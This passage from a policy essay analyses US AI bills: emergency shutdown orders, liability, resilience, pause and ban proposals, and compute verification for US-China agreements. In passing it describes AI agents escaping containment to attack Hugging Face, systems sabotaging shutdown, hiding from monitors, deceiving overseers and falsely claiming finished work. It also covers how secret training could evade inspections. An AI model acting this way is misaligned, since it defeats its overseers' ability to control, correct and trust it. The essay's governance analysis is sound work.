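| Who gives the order | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| Which systems | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computation, that a company offers to outsiders, and that earned it at least $500 million the year before |
| What evidence | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A listed incident that has already happened, outside testing |
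| What the order can do | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Anything proportionate, such as cutting off users or shutting the system down |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No stated limit |
| Highest civil penalty for defying it | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

Under the Frontier Act, an emergency would go roughly as follows:

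1. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. Until there is a final order, no court can intervene, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional.
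4. The secretary may then issue a final order, with written reasons. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The bill explicitly allows an order that doesn't identify a way to fix the model, so the secretary could stop a system that nobody knows how to make safe. If nobody ever found a way, repeated renewals of the order would amount to a ban.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvisation like that in June, although an administration could claim a different reason for acting.

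The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Frontier Act, likes that specialists assess the models and the Commerce Department intervenes only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The drawback is that if an assessor thinks a model is too risky but the danger isn't imminent, the company only has to respond in writing to a list of recommended corrections and publish a redacted version of the report. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, considered an earlier draft of the bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed its preemption of state laws, which they have since done.

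The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so the emergency power would weaken as more efficient training let developers build capable models below the threshold.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 cosponsors for the Frontier Act in mid-November. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee later that month, but Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

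### What evidence would activate the power

The Frontier Act defines its key phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk", in an oddly circular way, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Taken literally, the definition requires only the risk to be present, so the secretary could act against a model whose harm might be years away. A company would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster itself is close, and a court might well agree.

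The choice between these readings matters a great deal for loss of control. On the literal reading, evidence that a model deceives its overseers and could escape might be enough for the secretary to issue an order. On the company's reading, the secretary would have to wait for signs that the model was about to escape, which a capable system would have strong reason to hide. The sponsors could settle which reading applies by adding one sentence to the bill.

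Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, although Lieu's article describes a power over any model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Officials could still act on a warning sign even if nobody had been hurt. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage would qualify as an incident, but so would a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

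However, the incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would apply to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". An unreleased model also probably isn't covered, because it has no customers and no revenue. The department could fix the coverage problem, since it may change by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but it could not change the definition of an incident.

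Obernolte and Trahan's bill handles this case better because it covers development and internal use. It also makes any loss of control a reportable incident, while California's law requires a report only if somebody is hurt or killed. But the bill sets a much higher threshold for stopping the model. After a break-in that injured nobody, the secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of a much larger disaster before stopping it.

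### Whether an order would come in time

The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of the delays. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the bill had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The department might not have begun deciding what to order until then.

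An order also works only on copies that the company controls. The developer can't switch off copies that a model has made of itself on rented servers, or copies that people have downloaded after the developer published the model. The power would therefore be most useful before an escape, when the Kill Switch Act often wouldn't allow its use.

Officials may hesitate to shut down a model even when they have the evidence, because if hospitals and power companies have come to depend on it, the shutdown could itself cause deaths. The Kill Switch Act addresses this risk by directing the department to consider partial measures, such as slowing a system down or moving essential services to an earlier version. Lieu compares the power to the brakes on a car, but braking doesn't normally cut off services that other people need. A shutdown order would do more harm the longer this dependence has had to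 grow.

### If-then commitments

Both bills also leave the decision to one official, who "may" issue an order but does not have to. A secretary who agreed with President Trump that the danger is a hoax could choose never to issue one.

An if-then commitment reduces this discretion by fixing the response in advance, as would the triggered rules that Winter and Bullock suggest. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky (2024) described the idea as a commitment that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay developing or deploying it until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) sketched capabilities that could serve as triggers.

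The formula works well for weapons because developers already know some protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and better security against theft. Nobody can say what protections would be sufficient against a misaligned superintelligence, so the commitment becomes a promise to pause for an unknown length of time. Anthropic made a commitment of this sort and later abandoned it.

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Mengesha warns that false alarms undermine a trigger's credibility and lead to pressure to relax it, while missed detections let harm build up unnoticed. A legislature can reduce the damage from false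 alarms by making the first response inexpensive, such as a second round of testing, and reserving a halt for models that fail again.

People also get used to things that would once have alarmed them. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might well have promised to stop if an AI system tried to deceive the people checking its work. Chen and colleagues found eight cases of agents doing this in their experiments and reported it as one finding among many. A rule written early may be the only one that requires stopping after such behavior, though it may also have been too cautious.

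Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans from AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies. Each would say what it would do in a given scenario, and a public authority would look for gaps, such as companies and the government each planning to call the other. Participants could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, whereas Anthropic faced no such penalty when it gave up its pledge to pause.

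### Making developers pay

Liability makes a developer pay for harm its system causes and lets the developer decide how to prevent it, so a legislature doesn't have to specify the precautions. If a test costs $1 million and avoids $2 million of expected damage, a company liable for the damage will run the test without being told. The company knows its system better than Congress does, and it has a reason to keep looking for better ways to prevent harm.

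Several bills in Congress address liability for harm from AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who harm them by failing to take reasonable care. The harm can include emotional distress. Hawley gave parents and consumers as examples of who could sue. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that developers would spend time and money on protective measures at the expense of America's lead. According to Crowell & Moring, victims of hacking by AI agents could sue under two newer bills, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act. WLRN cites a report that drafts of a bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

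A rule based on reasonable care still depends on somebody knowing how the harm could have been prevented, because the victim usually has to show what the company should have done differently. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that training and deploying powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands or controls is similarly dangerous. A victim would then have to show only that the system caused the harm.

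Strict liability fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If a firm worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing a disaster, its expected liability is at most $1 billion, however large the loss.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Firm's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
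| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

In the last row, the firm bears a hundredth of the harm it risks. A precaution that cost $2 billion and halved the risk would save society $50 billion, but it would save the firm only $500 million, so a firm that cared only about money wouldn't take it. If the disaster were extinction, the firm would pay nothing, because no courts or people would be left.

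### Punitive damages for near misses

Because a company can't pay for the damage after a catastrophe, Weil proposes making it pay after a near miss. If a system did a modest amount of damage that could easily have been far worse, the court would award the victim compensation and add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took.

Let P be the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss, A the firm's assets and n the chance of a near miss. The damages that make up for the missing liability are

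D = P × (L − A) / n

In the last row of the table, the uncovered harm is 1% of $9.9 trillion, or $99 billion. If a near miss has a 10% chance of happening, the damages should be $990 billion, but the court could collect at most $100 billion, which is all the firm is worth. That would raise the firm's expected liability from $1 billion to about $11 billion, still only a ninth of the expected harm. The proposal works properly for smaller risks. If the chance of the catastrophe were 0.01%, the damages would be $9.9 billion, which the firm could pay.

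Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that a company couldn't escape liability by having few assets. Because insurers might have to pay, they would in effect regulate developers by inspecting them, charging more for risky behavior and refusing to cover the worst of it. But insurers usually set prices from past accidents, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Their resources are also limited. American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of surplus, which has to cover hurricanes and everything else they insure.

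Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would cover only a small part of a possible disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant now buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all the plants contribute to a common fund after a larger accident. The insurance and the fund together cover about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability near that amount. A similar fund for AI developers would give each company a reason to watch the others, which might ease the collective-action problem between them. A liability cap would weaken that incentive, because companies would not be liable for the full damage from the largest disasters.

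Another objection to Weil's proposal is that, to set the damages, a court would need the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which experts can't agree on. Constitutional limits on punitive damages might also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) leaves some room for Weil's idea because it let courts consider harm that might have happened, but judges might still reject an award thousands of times the actual damage.

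Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. Aviation regulators, by contrast, often waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes. Congress would have to reconcile the two approaches if it wanted both punitive damages and honest incident reports. An AI system that behaved well until it was sure of success wouldn't produce any near misses.

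I still think liability is one of the more useful options, because many AI disasters would be small enough for a large company to pay for. But it is a poor substitute for regulating the extinction risk.

### Hardening the targets

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands gets harder as training gets cheaper, and that a society that relies on doing so has few other defenses if it fails. They would rather put defenses where an attack does its damage. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, but a spam filter can check who sent the email and where its links lead. The filter also works on emails that criminals write themselves.

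Such measures appeal to legislators because they are worth having even if fears about AI are wrong. Members of Congress who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction can still agree to guard against pandemics and ransomware. They also do not have to predict which model will be dangerous or who will own it.

Screening DNA orders is a good example of this approach and also shows its limits. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers were able to update it only because the researchers told them about the problem first, and the best updated versions caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening also fails if a customer can order from a company that doesn't do it. Other defenses don't depend on recognizing the weapon. For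 example, a good respirator filters a virus regardless of who designed it.

Computer networks often stay vulnerable because people don't install the fixes they already have. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the weakness that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later, when it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. AI systems that find weaknesses faster will help defenders only if somebody installs the fixes. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September 2026, deals with AI agents instead. WLRN says it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

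Mengesha explains that resilience tends to get too little money because it is a public good. Its benefits spread across society, but whoever slows down or pays for spare capacity bears the costs. A DNA company that screens its customers pays for the checks and may lose business to one that doesn't, even though the screening makes everyone safer. AI developers have similar incentives, and their safety policies cover how to prevent a disaster in much more detail than how to work with others after one. Resilience therefore needs public money or a legal requirement, but legislators could at least base such a requirement on defenses that already exist.

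The main objection is that a sufficiently capable AI system could outwit the defenses. It wouldn't have to be especially clever if it kept trying. A defense that stops 999 attempts out of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of failing at least once against 1,000 independent attempts, and over a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. A more capable system could also study the defenses and choose a target nobody had thought to protect. Defenders would have their own AI, but if it were a copy of the attacking model, they would have to consider whether it might side with the attacker.

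Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become far more capable than people who use AI tools. They also expect people to keep control by limiting AI systems' access, as companies already do with employees and software. July's events give them some support, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But those agents had first escaped from an environment that OpenAI built to contain them. Resilience is worth paying for whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right about superintelligence, but if they are wrong, it may not be enough.

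## Pauses, bans and international agreements

Stopping AI development is the only measure a law can specify without anyone knowing how to make the technology safe. A law can ban anyone with enough chips from starting a training run above a certain size, and officials can check whether a company obeyed without judging whether its model is aligned. The idea also has some support inside the industry. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

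A pause achieves little unless researchers use the time, and whoever orders one has to say when it ends. A date is the easiest ending to specify. In March 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No company did, and Elon Musk, who had signed the request, announced his own AI company that July. Even if every company had paused, nobody had a reason to think six months would be enough.

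*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes tying the start and end of a pause to test results. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work. They would all resume once they had added precautions and met safety thresholds. Like other if-then commitments, this would work better for risks from weapons than for loss of control. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which had more than 50,000 signatures when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, sets a more demanding condition. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but it doesn't specify who would decide whether they agree.

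| Proposal | What stops | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months go by |
| *Coordinated Pausing*, 2023 | Work related to a dangerous ability found in a test | Developers add precautions and meet safety thresholds |
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
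| Sanders-Casar pause, 2026 | Training, changing or releasing the largest models | A new federal department has its staff and its rules |

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Sanders-Casar bill, formally the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers of advanced models, which the bill defines by training computation, have to stop. The Standard reports that they could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy any that they had not yet released.
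2. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules, with advice from a board of experts. The pause ends once the department is fully staffed and the rules are in place.
3. After that, a developer has to submit a plan before building an advanced model and get the department's final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
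4. The department keeps monitoring advanced models. It can order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or disable it.
5. Superintelligence remains illegal throughout, and the department supervises the destruction of any that somebody builds.

The last step may come too late, because a system that meets the bill's definition by being able to disempower humanity might also be able to stop officials from destroying it. The ban therefore has to work before anyone finishes building such a system.

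The penalties are far heavier than the state laws' fines of about $1 million. People who recklessly violate certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit its intellectual property, which Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty".

The weakest part of the bill is how the pause ends. The condition is that a new department exists, even if nobody has made progress on alignment. The president would nominate the department's secretary. A president who disliked the law could nominate somebody to write minimal rules quickly, and one who disliked AI companies could leave the job vacant and keep the pause going for years. The requirement that the department be "fully staffed" would also invite lawsuits, since federal departments nearly always have vacancies. A better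 condition would be a list of things the department must be able to do, such as test whether a model tries to evade shutdown.

Read literally, the ban on fine-tuning would also stop some of the safety work that a pause is meant to make time for. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues used to fix alignment failures mostly trained small models, which the bill doesn't cover. But during the pause, the bill would probably prohibit the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8, as well as fine-tuning a released model to correct a dangerous flaw. An exception for safety work would solve this, but it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary development as safety work.

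The bill also bans systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The first is fairly specific, but the second might already cover GPT-5.5, which in OpenAI's own tests sometimes claimed to have finished work that it hadn't.

Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

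In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked fellow Democrats to make the pause and the ban a priority from their first day in control. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends in January. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would probably veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and no AI safety bill has close to that much support.

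Stopping data center construction is an indirect way to slow AI down, and it has more public support. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. In November, voters considered about 45 local measures on data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to a count Landes cites in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Most of those voters were thinking about electricity bills and noise. They may be useful allies for people who fear superintelligence, but many could drop their opposition if a utility company offered them lower bills.

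### Requests for a way to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks for much less than the bill. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to build more capable AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures at first, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

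thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and points out that it is for mechanisms to use later, without any change of pace now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter therefore costs its signers almost nothing. But it identifies the right gap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as close to agreeing that they may soon have to slow down, though none can afford to do it alone. Tools for checking on rivals would make that less of an obstacle.

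Amodei went further in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

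Embedded evaluators are more useful than ordinary auditors because they can see unreleased models and plans for the next training run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can collapse when companies hide their progress from each other. Evaluators could make hiding harder if they were allowed to share information with one another. The second step may violate antitrust law because it involves competitors agreeing to delay their products, though Congress could grant an exemption, as Muehlhauser suggested in 2023. No American company can take Amodei's last step, which depends on China.

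### Two kinds of international agreement

MIRI wants governments to first build the legal and technical means to stop frontier development everywhere, and then use them, a strategy it calls "Off Switch and Halt". People who disagree about whether to halt could still cooperate on building the means, which is close to what the employees requested in their letter.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for the second stage. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is low enough to rule out training another model like DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, which took about three times as much computation. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) would have to be in a registered facility. People could keep using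 existing AI applications.

The draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training, which would otherwise weaken the limit on computation. This is the most intrusive part, because enforcing it means watching scientists rather than counting chips. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

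In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, Plan A slows development for ten years without ending it. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the slowdown is meant to give alignment research time to mature and to prevent any company or country from controlling superintelligence alone. Developers keep training better models under close observation, so researchers can study alignment on gradually more capable systems. Under MIRI's agreement, researchers would have to rely on older models and theory.

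Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that relative power is the difficult part of any deal. Plan A offers China access to research and time to catch up, which he thinks would make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment backed by inspections. This is a serious problem that better monitoring doesn't solve. Still, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, while each suspected the other of wanting an advantage. This was possible partly because their forces were roughly similar, so a deal on AI may become easier as China catches up, even if it does so without Plan A.

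*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection: the scenario's deal would reveal what everyone is doing but leave the rules to the strongest countries. Countries would ban a training practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considered it unsafe. MIRI's draft has fixed limits, which are easier to enforce but more likely to become outdated.

### How verification would work

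Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would start with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and they are hard to make.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Auditors at a few factories could record every new chip, and each owner would then report sales, moves and broken chips to a registry. China also makes AI chips, so it would have to admit auditors too. Chips that companies bought before the registry existed would be harder to count, since inspectors would have to match old sales records to the chips they find on site.

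**Finding the data centers.** A data center with a hundred thousand chips of the H100's generation uses roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, so it needs a substation and equipment that satellites can see. A thousand chips are much easier to hide because they use only about as much electricity as a large hospital. A registry helps because inspectors can see when chips are missing and know to look for them. A chip's response time can also show roughly where it is. If it answers a signal from a server at a known location within ten milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from that server, because the signal can't travel there and back faster than light. Nvidia has developed optional software that uses this principle.

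**Checking what the chips are used for** is the hard part, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Training a large model traditionally requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by limiting the connections between small groups. Reinforcement learning weakens this method because much of the work consists of having a model answer problems, which looks a lot like serving customers.

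Another approach is to make the operator keep records and rerun a sample of them. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, so that an inspector could later confirm that the declared work would produce those numbers. If a share f of a data center's work is secret training, and inspectors check k random pieces, the chance that they find at least one banned piece is

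1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the work were secret training, 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. If only 1% were, the same detection rate would take about 300 checks. These figures assume that the operator can't fake the records or keep chips out of the sample, and most of the remaining research is on how to prevent that.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Few factories, company sales records, export licenses | A compulsory registry, auditors in Chinese factories, a count of older chips |
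| Find the data centers | Satellite images, electricity records, optional location software | Agreed rights to inspect, a reliable way to find small sites |
| Check what they are doing | Company logs, laboratory methods for rerunning work | Tamper-proof records that protect trade secrets and that both governments trust |
| Find banned research | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Almost everything else |

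Plan A uses most of these steps, including auditors in chip factories and sites open to inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the necessary technology will be ready in one to two years. Even if that is optimistic, governments could start counting chips now, and the number of uncounted chips will grow each year they wait.

History suggests that countries negotiating an AI agreement shouldn't neglect verification. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in the world. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors stay outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

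### Whether a halt would hold

The most common objection to a domestic pause is that China would carry on. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry have raised it. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the new department to pursue agreements with other countries, but the pause would begin even without them.

How long America could pause alone depends on its lead and on how much its rivals rely on American progress. If the lead is L months, and a rival's progress falls to a share s of its former speed when American companies stop, the rival catches up after

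L / s

Suppose the United States paused alone with an eight-month lead. A rival that continued at full speed would catch up in eight months, or in 16 if it had relied on American research for half its progress. Sixteen months might be long enough to set up a competent agency, but it is far short of the decade that Plan A calls for, so a long pause needs an agreement.

A second objection is that somebody would train a dangerous model in secret. The table shows how long a training run would take on various numbers of hidden chips, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second.

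| Hidden chips | 10^24 calculations | 10^25 calculations | 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

MIRI chose 16 chips because an unregistered group of that size would take years to break the limit, as the first row shows. The AI Futures Project thinks countries couldn't declare 1% of their chips. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million such chips, which is about the right order of magnitude, that 1% is 200,000. Together, they could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about two weeks, though in practice they would be scattered among many owners.

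Under Plan A, a secret project might not matter much, because the inspected projects would have far more chips and would stay ahead of it. After a complete halt, a secret project of the same size would be the most advanced in the world. A strict agreement therefore needs better verification than a loose one, which is a problem for people who want the strictest agreement as soon as possible.

Secret projects become easier over time as training becomes more efficient, which also weakens a compute threshold. Epoch estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, after ten years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by running a single chip for seven weeks. Progress would be slower under a halt, because much of the improvement comes from experiments on large clusters, which the halt would stop. If efficiency improved only 1.3-fold a year, matching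 the same model after ten years would take 1,000 chips about seven months, and inspectors would have some chance of finding that many chips. How long a halt could remain effective therefore depends heavily on whether it slows research, and governments know less about verifying that than any other part of a halt.

A halt that fails after five years is still worth something if researchers use the time well and companies don't stockpile chips in the meantime.

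### What a halt would cost

Delaying AI delays its benefits, some of which could save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means about six million more deaths, or 0.075% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting lives only, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

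Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of research would remove a hundredth of it should favor the delay, since it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should not favor it unless the year would remove a much larger share of the risk. The estimate of a tenth may well be too high or too low. New medicines have to go through clinical trials, so a year's delay in AI might delay them by less than a year.

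Pausing the largest models would still allow much useful AI. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialized systems that predict protein shapes need much less computation than a frontier chatbot. But the ban on fine-tuning would prevent a hospital or drug company from adapting one of the largest models to its own work.

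Enforcement would also give officials a lot of power. A department that approves every advanced model could favor a president's friends or punish companies that criticize him. The government never published its June order against Anthropic, which shows how little officials might have to explain. International enforcement would reach further, because MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover university laboratories and fairly small companies. Tyler Cowen's complaint about a surveillance society for computers applies to that limit much more than to a registry of large data centers.

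Supporters can reply that a few executives already hold this power and are accountable mainly to investors. That is true, but it offers little comfort to someone who trusts neither executives nor officials. A better answer is to limit what officials can see and do. A registry can record where chips are without recording how people use them, and Congress can require officials to publish their reasons for every order to stop and to allow quick appeals. The Frontier Act has some protections of this kind. An international agreement would have nothing comparable to restrain the strongest governments, so smaller countries might reasonably fear that the limits would apply only to them in practice.

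### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

This is much less than the urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" that Representative Ro Khanna had called for two days earlier. An incident channel lets one government warn the other that a system has escaped, but it doesn't limit what either can train. Trump has also left himself little room to negotiate a limit. In the week of the visit, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

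Modest communication channels have sometimes led to broader agreements. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than seven weeks later they and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI could likewise cover only training runs too large to hide. It would miss anything a developer could do with a few thousand chips, and more efficient training would shrink its coverage every year. But the two governments could sign it before anyone had worked out how to verify limits on the rest of AI development.
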